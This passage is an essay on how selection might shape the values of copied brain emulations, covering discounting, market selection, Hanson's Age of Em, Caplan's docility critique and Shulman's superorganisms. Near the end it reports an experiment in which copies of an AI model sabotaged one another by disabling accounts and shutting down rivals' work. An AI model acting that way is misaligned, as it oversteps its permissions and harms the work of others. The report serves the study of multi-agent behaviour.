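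When a descendant is an exact copy, the factor of two disappears. In general, the first term in Rogers's formula is (−ln *r*)/*T*, where *r* is the fraction of genes that parent and offspring share. The value of *r* is one half for a sexually produced child and 1 for an exact copy, for which the term is zero. Rogers makes this point and criticises Hansson and Stuart for unrealistically assuming that offspring are genetically identical to their parents. That assumption is false for humans but would be true of emulations at the moment of copying.

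In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) expected that as people found ways other than sex to pass on information, selection would favour the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction. The result would be "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". (Bayesians revise their beliefs according to the laws of probability.) Hanson credited the factor of two to Hansson and Stuart, but it is Rogers's result. Copying might also remove another source of impatience. In Rogers's model, young adults discount the future heavily partly because their fertility will decline, but a mind that runs as software need not become harder to copy as it ages.

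Switching to asexual reproduction may not increase patience, however. In the model that Robson and colleagues built to test Rogers's idea, a sexual parent values a child's survival at half its full worth, and so puts more resources into staying alive and fewer into the child. Adults then live longer and have more reason to care about the future, so under plausible conditions sexual reproduction increases patience. The case for patient digital minds is therefore stronger when it relies on direct competition between minds that reinvest and minds that spend.

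### Selection by wealth

Markets can select among traders by changing each trader's share of total wealth, which can grow without the trader having children. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of selection in a 1992 paper and later surveyed the subject in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). They ask whether markets shift wealth towards traders who make good decisions. They insist that their models are not biological, since nothing in a market corresponds to genes.

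Saving is the simplest case, because lineages that reinvest more of their earnings grow faster. Suppose two lineages both earn 10% on their wealth each period, and one reinvests all of its earnings while the other reinvests 80% and spends the rest. The first lineage's wealth grows by 10% per period and the second's by 8%. If they start with equal wealth, the first has (1.10 ÷ 1.08)^100, or about 6 times as much as the second after 100 periods, and about 9,600 times as much after 500.

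If everyone saves equally, the traders who come to hold the market are those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Investment returns multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Over many rounds, a fortune's growth rate therefore approaches the average logarithm of the factors that multiply it. Take a bet with even odds that either triples the stake or destroys it. A trader who stakes a fraction *f* of a fortune ends a round with 1 + 2*f* times as much after a win and 1 − *f* times as much after a loss. The long-run growth rate is

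½ ln(1 + 2*f*) + ½ ln(1 − *f*)

which is highest when 2/(1 + 2*f*) = 1/(1 − *f*), so that *f* = ¼. The table shows what happens to one unit of wealth at different stakes.

| Share of wealth staked each round | After one win and one loss | After 50 wins and 50 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | about 47 |
| 25% | 1.125 | about 361 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.625 | less than one billionth |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

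Because the bet is favourable, staking everything maximises average wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. But after ten rounds that average comes entirely from the one trader in 1,024 who has won every time and holds 59,049 times the original stake, while all the others have lost everything. A trader who cares only about average wealth will therefore almost certainly disappear from the market.

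Markets also reward accurate beliefs if traders save equally. Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of two assets pays out, and traders divide their wealth between the assets according to the odds they believe in. One trader believes the true odds and another thinks heads has a 60% chance. Relative to the first trader's wealth, the second's rises by a fifth after each heads and falls by a fifth after each tails, so after 50 of each it is down to about 13% of the first's. But if the accurate trader saves 95% of their wealth each round and the mistaken one saves 98%, the mistaken one has nearly three times as much wealth after the same 100 rounds.

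Blume and Easley, and separately Alvaro Sandroni, modelled traders who choose how much to save in a market where they can insure against every outcome. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs prevailed, whatever their attitude to risk. A cautious trader can make up for safer bets by saving more. So it is easier to predict that surviving lineages will be patient and well informed than that they will have logarithmic preferences.

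Firms that survive in a market do not necessarily do the best they can for their owners. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while some that keep more money in reserve survive. After enough time, practically none of the surviving firms has been maximising profits. Similarly, a lineage might last because it kept larger reserves than its members would have chosen for their own benefit.

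### Separate risks and shared risks

A lineage of many copies can survive bets that would ruin an individual, provided that the copies bet separately and share the results. If 1,000 copies each stake everything on their own coin, about half lose everything and the others triple their money. The lineage then has close to 1.5 times as much as before, and the winners can pay to replace the losers. After ten rounds it has about 58 times its original wealth, compared with about three times if each copy had staked only a quarter of its wealth in each round. Under these conditions selection favours near risk neutrality, which means judging a bet almost entirely by its average result and giving little weight to how widely the results vary.

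If one coin decides the bet for all the copies, a lineage that stakes everything has an even chance of dying out in the first round. A lineage whose copies share a coin does no better than a single trader and should stake a quarter of its wealth.

Robson and Robalino derive the same contrast for offspring. If each member of a type has an even chance of leaving *f*₁ or *f*₂ offspring, the type's long-run growth rate is

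- ln((*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2) when each member's luck is separate
- (ln *f*₁ + ln *f*₂)/2 when all members have the same luck

With *f*₁ = 2 and *f*₂ = ½, a type whose members have separate luck grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation, or about 87 over 20 generations. If they share their luck, good and bad generations typically cancel out and the type does not grow. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, but selection favours much more caution when the risk is shared.

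Even when risks are separate and selection favours being risk-neutral about offspring, it favours caution with income if each extra unit of income adds fewer offspring than the last. Copies of digital minds might need less of this caution, since the second million dollars buys about as much hardware as the first. But copies share the same training and blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake at once. A lineage could reduce this shared risk by spreading its copies across trades, sites and software versions.

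Shared risks may also explain why humans are less patient than their mortality suggests. Robson and Robalino imagine foragers who bear 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to 45, a rate based on the Ache people of Paraguay. If nobody died before 45, the population would grow by 5.5% a year. Long-run growth was close to zero, so deaths must have cancelled all of that growth, but ordinary accidents and disease account for only about 2 points of it. A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that only 3% of people survive would account for the rest. It would add one percentage point to a person's yearly risk of death but take about 3.5 points off long-run growth. Selection would then favour discounting at 5.5% a year, in line with most estimates from outside the laboratory, though some experiments give higher figures.

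The catastrophes are the weak part of this explanation. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that the number of human ancestors once fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000, somewhat less than a million years ago. A yearly chance of 1% implies such a disaster every century on average, and one known collapse is weak evidence for that rate.

Economists also disagree about when shared risk matters. Robatto and Szentes found no difference between shared and separate risks in a model where birth and death rates vary continuously and do not depend on age. Robson and Larry Samuelson later showed that the difference usually returns when individuals have to grow up before they reproduce. Copies do not have to grow up first, so they may be closer to Robatto and Szentes's case than any animal is. If so, shared changes in the rate of copying might matter no more than separate ones. But a disaster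 that destroyed most copies at once would still damage the lineage much more than the same average number of scattered losses.

Oprea and Robalino found some experimental evidence that people dislike shared risk. They asked subjects to stack up to 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height. Subjects earned money for each box but got nothing if the laser hit their stack. A risk-neutral subject would have stacked 25 boxes, but the average was 19.5. Subjects took less risk when the same shot also decided the pay of 30 other people, even when their choice affected only their own pay. The effect was small. When subjects chose for the whole group, it was about as large as the difference in caution between men and women.

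### Where the models fall short

If human preferences had fully adapted to selection, people would save much more than they do. Collins notes that saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden-rule rate, while Asian countries come closer and may exceed it. In his Overcoming Bias post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson sees similar evidence in financial markets, where investments have long paid more than the economy's growth rate. Anyone who took a long view could buy future influence cheaply, but hardly anyone does.

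Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still control human culture, so that people discount by a factor of two per generation, as Rogers proposed. People may be so bad at long-term planning, and so prone to steal or waste what others have set aside, that cultures have learned to invest in converts and children instead. Or cultures may not have found a reliable way to save for the distant future. He leans towards the third explanation, which would mean that much of the selection for patience has yet to happen. Emulations that could manage their own lineage's money for centuries might avoid some of the theft and waste, but they would start out as bad at long-term planning as humans are.

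Most of these models also assume a stable environment. Collins and colleagues note that the human taste for fat and sugar helped when calories were scarce but now contributes to obesity. They conclude that evolutionary theory has so far given economists little help in choosing a specific discount rate or level of risk aversion.

A type can also accumulate wealth but leave few descendants. Collins and colleagues cite a study by Kaplan and others in which men had fewer grandchildren than they could have had, apparently because parents spent too much on too few children. In another model, having a small, rich family is a long-term strategy because the wealth eventually pays for more descendants. But people from large families tend to have large families, which suggests that having more children leads to more descendants.

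Copying ties a lineage's wealth more closely to its population, because money can buy copies at the price of hardware. Even so, one lineage might consist of a single mind with a vast portfolio of shares, and another of a million workers who own nothing. The first would count for more in Blume and Easley's models, which track wealth, and the second in Hansson and Stuart's, which track population.

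A worker earning only subsistence wages has nothing to reinvest. In the economy Hanson describes, the wealth would belong to hardware owners and those who lend to emulations, who might be humans, firms or a few rich lineages. Selection for saving and careful betting would act mainly on how these owners and lenders invest. Lenders would choose which workers to copy, so a patient worker would spread only if patience made it more productive or more likely to repay its loan.

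## Which people would be copied most, and with what attitudes

Lenders who finance copies can choose only among people whose brains have been scanned. As long as nobody can redesign an emulation, selection can change how many copies of each person exist, but it cannot make a copy more able or more frugal than the original.

Selective copying may be enough to change the population of emulations quickly. Evolution in animals is slow partly because each improvement has to wait for a mutation or a new mixture of genes. Hanson expects values among emulations to shift without any mutation, because a few of the first people scanned would already be willing to work for very little.

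### Choosing from 1,000 people

As an illustration, suppose technicians scan 1,000 people who can all do a job equally well, and upkeep costs $10 a day. Each person has a minimum income below which they refuse to be copied or to keep doing the job. The median person requires $40 a day on top of upkeep. The logarithm of this extra amount follows a bell curve, and each standard deviation below the median halves the amount, so about one person in six would accept $20 extra or less.

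| Daily wage | People out of 1,000 still willing to be copied |
|---|---|
| $100 | 879 |
| $50 | 500 |
| $30 | 159 |
| $20 | 23 |
| $15 | 1 |

At $20, all the new copies come from 23 people. The last person typically stops being copied at about $14, and by then almost every worker in the trade is a copy of that person. The other 999 need not be poor or dead, since they may live on investments. Hanson advises people who dislike the idea of being copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

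With only 10 people scanned, the wage would typically stop at about $24, with 100 at about $17, and with a million at about $11.40. Once the sample is large, scanning more people lowers the wage only a little, but it may replace the person behind most of the copies, since one newcomer with a slightly lower minimum can displace a lineage of billions. The calculation assumes that the bell curve holds at its far end, where a single unusual person decides the outcome. If nobody could bear to live on less than $20, scanning more people would not push the wage below that.

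Differences in ability make the sample smaller. If only 10 of the 1,000 can do the job well enough, and they are no more frugal than the rest, the wage stops near $24, as if technicians had scanned only those 10. Ability also matters because the wages in Hanson's argument are per unit of product, not per hour. A lawyer who needs $14 a day and drafts one contract costs $14 per contract. One who needs $20 and drafts two costs $10 per contract, and gets the loan. Near subsistence, modest differences in ability can outweigh any remaining difference in frugality, because upkeep alone is $10 and even a lawyer who wanted nothing beyond it would be less than 30% cheaper than the one who needs $14.

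A copy inherits all of the original's traits, including those that played no part in its selection. If the cheapest good lawyer loves opera and distrusts strangers, so will millions of copies. Copying keeps useful and accidental traits together, whereas sexual reproduction gradually separates them by reshuffling genes. Because the copies would come from so few originals, human averages would be a poor guide to any of their traits that don't affect output or cost.

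The first people uploaded would not be a random sample either. In 1994 Hanson suggested that many of them might be cryonics patients, people who arranged to have their bodies frozen at death, because permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson expects scanning to destroy the brain at first and the volunteers to be people with high incomes at the peak of their careers. Technicians would soon move on to scanning the most promising children. An adult who agrees to have a healthy brain destroyed probably already has unusual views about death.

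### The attitudes that would spread

Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever earns a lineage the highest long-term return on its money, because money buys copies directly. Emulations would value life even when it was hard or short. They would give up "frills", meaning consumption that does not pay for itself, but would keep spending on skills and rest that do, rather than try to be as poor as possible.

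The same reasoning applies to the desire for copies. Suppose three lineages each own $1 million, and a copy costs $1,000 to set up. Copies earn 20% a year on that cost until they make up half of a lineage's wealth. Further copies lose 10% a year because they have no good work to do. Other investments earn 5%. Each lineage keeps a constant share of its wealth in copies.

| Lineage | Share of wealth in copies | Yearly growth | Copies at the start | Copies after 30 years |
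|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy | 20% | 8% | 200 | about 2,000 |
| Moderate | 50% | 12.5% | 500 | about 17,000 |
| Eager | 100% | 5% | 1,000 | about 4,300 |

The eager lineage, whose members copy themselves because they like company, is the most numerous for the first ten years. After that, the moderate lineage outnumbers it. Hanson draws the same general conclusion, that people too shy about copying lose out from the start and people who "go wild" lose out later.

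Attitudes to deletion affect which ventures a lineage will try. Suppose it costs $100 to launch a copy on a speculative project. One project in ten succeeds and brings in $2,000. The other copies run out of money, and the operator deletes them. A lineage that launches 1,000 such copies spends $100,000 and collects about $200,000, if the projects succeed or fail independently. About 900 of the copies are deleted. People who regard each deletion as a death will refuse the plan. Others may agree with Hanson that it is little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since the copy loses only the experience since it was last copied. He expects selection to favour the second attitude.

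He thinks the wish for children may be the hardest value to change. Early emulation technology probably could not create a baby's brain, and even when it could, an adult copy would almost always be a better investment. An emulation might therefore keep wanting children that its lineage could not afford.

### Lenders who look for extremes

If lenders chose at random, the population would change only as fast as the wage fell. Hanson thinks investors with foresight would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because such people are the most likely to repay.

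Lenders would have a reason to favor frugal candidates even while wages were high. Suppose the wage is $60 a day and training costs $4,600. A trainee who insists on keeping $50 a day can repay $10 a day and needs 460 days to clear the debt, ignoring interest. One who can live on $14 a day can repay $46 and clear it in 100 days. A lender who interviewed all 1,000 candidates at the outset would finance the frugal one first, before low wages forced anyone to drop out.

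Lenders would also care whether borrowers keep their promises. Hanson suggests they might refuse loans to every copy of a person if one copy had defaulted on purpose. Honest originals would then have an advantage even if they were no more frugal than others.

Interviews are unreliable because people may be wrong about what they could endure. But an operator could test a copy for a month, then restart it from the same saved state under different conditions. Hanson warns that someone might combine such experiments with drugs or even torture to change values faster, though he suspects that ordinary human values vary enough to make such methods unnecessary.

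### Working life in *The Age of Em*

In 1994, Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, he raises the number to about a thousand, roughly one in eight million of the people alive today. According to *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, the top few lineages of copies would slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital through luck, further adjustments to their minds and growing knowledge of which lineage does which job best.

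Hanson compares these people in ability and drive to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and describes them as "focused workaholics" who love their jobs. He expects them to be unusually smart, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and more likely to be married, to be religious and to wake early. These are among his better-supported predictions, because they come from research on which workers are most productive today. But a correlation among ordinary employees may not hold among the best thousand people in the world. Married people may also be more productive for reasons that would not apply to a copy that exists for an afternoon.

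The comparison with billionaires is also weak because today's high achievers are rewarded with wealth and fame, and few have shown that they would work as hard for $14 a day. If the ablest people also demand the most, fewer people are both able and frugal than if the two traits were unrelated. Hanson can reply that cheap virtual comforts would make a low income easier to bear. He also argues, in a passage Caplan quotes, that poverty would carry less shame where nearly everyone was poor.

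Most emulations at any moment would be what Hanson calls "spurs", copies that split off to do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Many tasks would take about an hour of the spur's own time. The spur's lineage doesn't have to pay for it to rest after the task, but loses whatever the spur learned.

Copying would also let emulations spend most of their time working yet remember more rest than work. Suppose an emulation rests for 16 hours and then splits into ten copies, each of which works for eight hours and ends. Together, the original and the copies spend 16 hours resting and 80 working, but every copy remembers more rest than work, even in its last minute. Hanson similarly says that most emulations would work hard most of the time but remember a good deal of recent leisure. They would also remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for, which he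 thinks would make them more grateful to exist than people are now.

The historical evidence is stronger for the long hours than for the spurs. Hanson reports in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. The twelve-hour working day he forecasts comes to 72 hours over a six-day week, which is within that range, or 84 hours over seven days, which is above it.

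The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expects competition to remove leisure entirely, partly through drugs and changes to the mind. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replies that workers who take breaks get more done, and that this does not seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and people who focus only on their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. This is a reasonable defence of rest and friendship for minds that still work like human brains, but it is weaker for a spur, which can rest before it splits off and may never meet its colleagues again.

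Nobody has been in a spur's position, so the prediction that spurs would end willingly relies on analogy. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, describes ending spurs as a huge potential source of conflict, because each would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. But it acknowledges that a spur with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to organise a rebellion.

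Hanson's *Ems Like Alters?* compares spurs to "alters", the distinct identities of someone with multiple personalities. He argues that alters seem to have their own beliefs and memories, yet the public accepts that clinicians try to get rid of them as quickly as possible. He adds that people in poor societies have accepted the killing of slaves and of the unproductive elderly. But these examples mostly show that people can accept the deaths of others, whereas a spur has to accept its own. Someone who sincerely agrees in the morning that a spur's ending is only lost memory may feel differently in the evening, on learning that they are the spur. Selection could still favour people who do not change their minds, since a copy that refuses to end costs its lineage money, but only if enough such people exist.

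### Would the most copied people be docile?

Hanson often predicts how emulations would behave from how humans behave in the same situation. Caplan objects that this conflicts with Hanson's claim that almost all emulations would descend from a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Investors could pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. The behavior of ordinary people would then be a poor guide to the behavior of emulations.

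Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of emulations to be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He argues that most people would not regard them as human and that they would not be legally human. At first, humans would control which brains were copied and under what conditions. Owners could learn exactly how much a worker could do by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then hold every later copy to the same standard. In another Econlib post, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners don't have to spend anything on forcing them to obey.

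Caplan tested how much of the book depends on this by checking claims from five random pages, and concluded that Hanson was 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reviewed the same claims and counted 63% as wrong by Caplan's standards, or 31% if emulations were not robot-like. Docility strengthens some predictions and reverses others. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan argues that robot-like workers make it even more likely that the economy would replace inefficient practices quickly. But he expects more product variety, where Hanson expects less, because the customers who matter would be extremely wealthy humans.

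Both sides agree that competition would select for productivity, but they disagree about what productive people are like. Hanson says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research suggesting robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reports that docility is linked mainly to neuroticism, which lowers productivity, and only partly to agreeableness, which raises it in most jobs. He found no data on how docility affected the prices of American slaves, but he reports that buyers paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, which is some evidence that owners valued obedience. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some of the review's statements simply wrong and others contestable.

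Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how well fear motivates workers. Hanson says that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. Caplan answers that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly under threat of death. That is a single case, and fear may not have been the scientists' main motive. But Caplan is right that we can learn little about how captive workers would behave from studying free ones.

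Owners might also find fast workers hard to supervise. Commenting on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey points out that a human who checked on typical emulations once a day would do so only once every three or four years of their experience. He compares them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and doubts that slavery would work well with such infrequent checks. Emulations could supervise one another at their own speed, but then the owner would have to trust the supervisors.

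Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, adds that if scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Emulations are therefore unlikely to begin as slaves, but they could still be enslaved later. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill every job where slavery was profitable, whatever the character of the other volunteers.

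### Consent and devotion

Someone may agree to be copied into a low-paid job without feeling any devotion to the employer. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant calls it fanciful to select for people who would donate everything to an employer. In a low-wage economy, lenders only need to find people willing to make copies that earn low wages. If many people are willing, this takes little selection.

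Lenders who select for a rare trait give up ability to get it. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and is unrelated to attitudes. The best of 1,000 people would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If half of them consent to low-paid copying, the best of those 500 would still average about 3.0 above it. But if only one of the 1,000 is truly devoted to employers, a lender who insists on devotion can expect a worker of only average ability.

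Investors who insist on devotion give up less ability when they have more candidates. A million people would include about 1,000 devoted ones, and the best of those would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in ability, compared with about 4.9 for the best of the whole million. Caplan's prediction is more plausible if investors can examine a large part of humanity, and if devotion raises output enough to make up for the lost ability.

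Another participant in *Superintelligence 18* thinks consent would be easy to get even with almost no guarantees, for example from egoists who do not identify with their copies and so do not care what happens to them. But an egoist's copy is also an egoist and would care a great deal about what happens to itself. It might reject everything the original agreed to. Lenders would do better with someone whose copies would still be willing.

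Another participant observes that workers paid near subsistence would have little to donate anyway. Devoted workers might still benefit an employer by working harder or being more honest when nobody is watching, which would be especially valuable if fast workers are as hard to supervise as McCluskey thinks.

### Values that change with age

Once copies of the most extreme people fill a trade, selection has used up the variation in the original sample. Hanson expects values to evolve after that only as fast as they can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He thinks members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from one another, including in their values. His only evidence is an unsourced claim that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart.

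Even modest drift in what copies want would let lenders select among them. In the example, the most frugal of the 1,000 people wanted about $4.40 a day on top of upkeep. Suppose 1,000 copies of that person work for some decades, after which the extra amount they want still has a median of $4.40 but varies by a factor of 1.5 per standard deviation. The least demanding copy would typically want only about $1.20. If lenders made all new workers from that copy, the wage could fall from about $14.40 to $11.20 without anyone scanning another brain.

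Drift could equally make workers more demanding, or tired of a job they once loved. Drawing on research into how personality changes with age, Hanson predicts that older emulations would prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, and be more trusting, more conscientious and less neurotic. Most working emulations would be at least 50 subjective years old, and some would be centuries old. The research covers only a human lifespan, so what happens to values after that is a guess.

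Operators could undo changes they disliked by restoring an earlier saved copy. Saved copies would also limit how far values could drift. Hanson thinks minds grow inflexible with experience and, within a few subjective centuries, could no longer compete with younger ones. Replacing them with fresh copies from the same archive would restore their original values as well as their flexibility. To keep a useful change, the operator would have to save a later version of the mind, which would already have used up some of its working life.

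## Why groups of copies might behave as one organism

A worker restored from a saved copy keeps its loyalties as well as its skills. Carl Shulman thinks this could lead whole lineages to compete as units. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argues that selection among emulations would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The term comes from biology, where it describes colonies of ants or bees in which most members never breed. Shulman makes the same case for AI programs in general in his talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

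### What a lineage gains by deleting its members

People do their best work for only part of the day because they get tired, bored and distracted, and have to sleep. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state at its most productive moment. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that state, then delete it and run a fresh one on the same hardware. If a job takes longer than the peak lasts, one copy could first learn what the job requires. The operator would then save that copy and start a new copy from it for each part of the job.

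Suppose a rested emulation produces 10 units of work in its best hour, but averages 6 an hour over an eight-hour day and rests for the other sixteen hours, so it produces 48 units a day. The same hardware would produce 240 units a day if it ran a new copy of the rested emulation every hour. Cutting out rest triples the output, and working only at the peak multiplies it by about another 1.7. Hanson's example of a copy that works for eight hours and then ends captures the first gain. Shulman thinks the gain might be severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

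Training could bring larger gains because its gains accumulate. A lineage could try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the copy that does best, delete the others and start the next round from the winner. If the methods' effects on output have a standard deviation of 5%, the best of 1,000 copies would be about 16% more productive than average. After five rounds, output would have roughly doubled and the lineage would have deleted nearly 5,000 copies. If half the variation in test scores is luck, each round would gain 11% or 12% instead of 16%.

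Shulman would extend the trials to software changes that imitate drugs, brain surgery or altered genes. Most of these would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so a lineage that had to keep every failed copy running could do very few such experiments. Rivals could adopt any method that works on everyone, but methods that suit only one mind's peculiarities would give its lineage a lasting advantage.

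Copying also makes loyalty testing cheaper per emulation. An employer could put one emulation through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software, then save the state that passed and copy it. As with training, the cost would be spread across all the copies. Experience might change a copy's loyalties, though, so the test results would stay valid only if the copies agreed to be deleted before they had time to change.

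### Why members might agree

Some people already hold views of identity that make deletion acceptable. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that survival matters because of psychological connection, such as continuing memories and intentions, and not because the same individual continues to exist. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. This is only indirect evidence, because the traveller has a successor who remembers stepping into the machine, while a deleted worker leaves only sibling copies with no memory of its last hour.

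Others might regard deletion as a real death and accept it for a cause. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country. She might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

Even someone who cares only about their own future could found a superorganism. Suppose Alice will soon become two copies, and for now she cares equally about both. If each copy later cares only about itself, the two may waste effort competing. Alice would do better to train herself beforehand so that the copies care about each other. This depends on finding a training method that changes what people want, since a copy that only remembers promising to be generous might break the promise.

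### Outbidding everyone else

Suppose a machine costs $10 a day to rent. If an ordinary worker earns $100 a day and a member of a superorganism earns $110, both can easily pay the rent. But once copying has pushed the ordinary worker's earnings down to $10, the superorganism gets $11 of work from the same machine. It can offer $10.50 in rent and still make a profit, which an ordinary worker with no other income cannot match. Shulman concludes that even a modest productivity advantage could let superorganisms overwhelmingly dominate an unregulated market. A country could forbid superorganisms, but it might then fall behind a country that allowed them.

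Shulman also imagines a contest between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care mainly about themselves. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would therefore face a 90% chance of death if their side attacked. For superorganisms, these losses would be no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen every day, because they could build new hardware with the spoils of war and refill it from saved copies.

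Whether the loss would be routine depends on how fast the winner recovers. Growing back from 10% to full strength takes 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if hardware doubles every month. But the retaliation would probably also destroy factories, and Hanson expects emulations to fear war's destruction even if they need not fear death. Until the winner recovered, it would also be vulnerable to any third power that had stayed out of the fighting.

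An emulation could run such a risk without being part of a superorganism. Even if it cared only about itself, it would have much less to fear from a war than a human does, provided it counted being restored from a distant backup as survival.

### Hamilton's rule among copies

Biologists explain self-sacrifice among relatives with Hamilton's rule, named after W. D. Hamilton. A gene for helping spreads when

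*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which *The purpose of adaptation* defines as the statistical association between their heritable traits. Suppose a helper gives up ten offspring so that a relative can have twelve more.

| Recipient | Relatedness | Weighted benefit | Does helping spread? |
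|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 1 | 12 | Yes |
| Full sister of an ant or bee worker | 0.75 | 9 | No |
| Full human sibling | 0.5 | 6 | No |

Suppose an individual gives up having 10 offspring to help another. For selection to favor this sacrifice, a human sibling would need to have more than 20 extra offspring as a result, but an identical copy would need only 11. A small gain in productivity could therefore be enough to make self-sacrifice spread among copies.

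Ants and bees form superorganisms without being clones. A worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers, which averages 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains that selection therefore favours raising siblings if a worker can raise slightly more of them than she could offspring. The same is true of copies, since a copy is as closely related to its siblings as to copies made from itself.

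Copies have less to gain than ants from competing to reproduce. If a worker ant takes over from the queen, she raises her own offspring instead of siblings and loses nothing. But her sisters must then raise nieces and nephews, to whom they are less closely related, so they have reason to resist. Workers in some species stop one another from breeding, and in some colonies they kill the queen. In a group of clones, all members have a relatedness of 1, so none has a genetic reason to care which of them multiplies. *Mutational meltdown of putative microbial altruists in Streptomyces coelicolor colonies* reports that groups of cells descended from a single cell show more specialisation than groups formed when separate cells come together, whose members may be less closely related.

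### Same origin, different aims

Copies have a relatedness of 1 only at the moment of copying. A cell passes on its DNA, which stays almost the same whether the cell becomes part of the liver or the brain. An emulation passes on its friendships, grudges and doubts, so experience changes what its copies inherit, much as mutation does. In the example above, selection stops favoring helping once relatedness falls below 0.83, so even moderate divergence between copies could end it.

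Bodies have a slower version of the same problem. Bourke notes that mutations build up over many cell divisions and that some cause cancer, in which a line of cells multiplies at the body's expense. A new body starts again from one cell. Returning a superorganism's workers to a saved state would serve the same purpose, and could happen every day.

Hamilton's rule also predicts which dispositions will spread, but not what a newly copied person will feel. Human brains evolved in a world where nobody met a copy of themselves. If someone who wants a promotion is copied, each of the two resulting people will want it for themselves. Identical twins are often close, but they usually keep their money separate. People who would treat a copy's success as their own are unusual, so selection would have to favor them or training would have to produce them.

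Aphids show that clones don't automatically favour one another. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* found that in some species, relatedness made no difference to whom an aphid attacked, how long the contest lasted or who won. There is very little evidence that aphids can recognise members of their own clone, although the contests may be a form of cooperation. According to *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition in the pea aphid*, the mixing of clones on a plant can hinder the evolution of soldiers that defend the colony. Emulations should find it easier to identify their relatives, since Hanson expects them to want reliable records of who was copied from whom.

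Experiments with AI agents test this more directly. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one in which three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's work. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. These agents took their aims from their instructions, so the result doesn't show how copies of a person would behave, but it does show that identical minds don't always cooperate when their jobs conflict.

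### Hanson's alternative

Hanson agrees that employers would make large numbers of short-lived copies, but in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he denies that the copies would need to share values. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and they often lost out to others who used resources more efficiently. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to similar terms, under which the copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay to live. Finding emulations that would accept these terms, like finding ones that would accept low-paid work, would take much less selection than finding devoted ones.

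Lineages would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves against theft and enslavement by copies of other people. Hanson argues that once a legal system exists for that purpose, extending it to disputes within a lineage costs little more.

This reply greatly reduces the advantage in Shulman's selection step. The severalfold gain in output is relative to workers who refuse deletion, and a lineage that relies on contracts can have it too. Suppose both kinds of lineage get 240 units of work a day from a machine. If enforcing contracts uses up 5% of output and keeping values aligned uses up 8%, the contract lineage is left with 228 units and the superorganism with about 221. At subsistence wages, that difference is enough for the contract lineage to win. The superorganism would win if the percentages were reversed, and nobody knows what either percentage would be.

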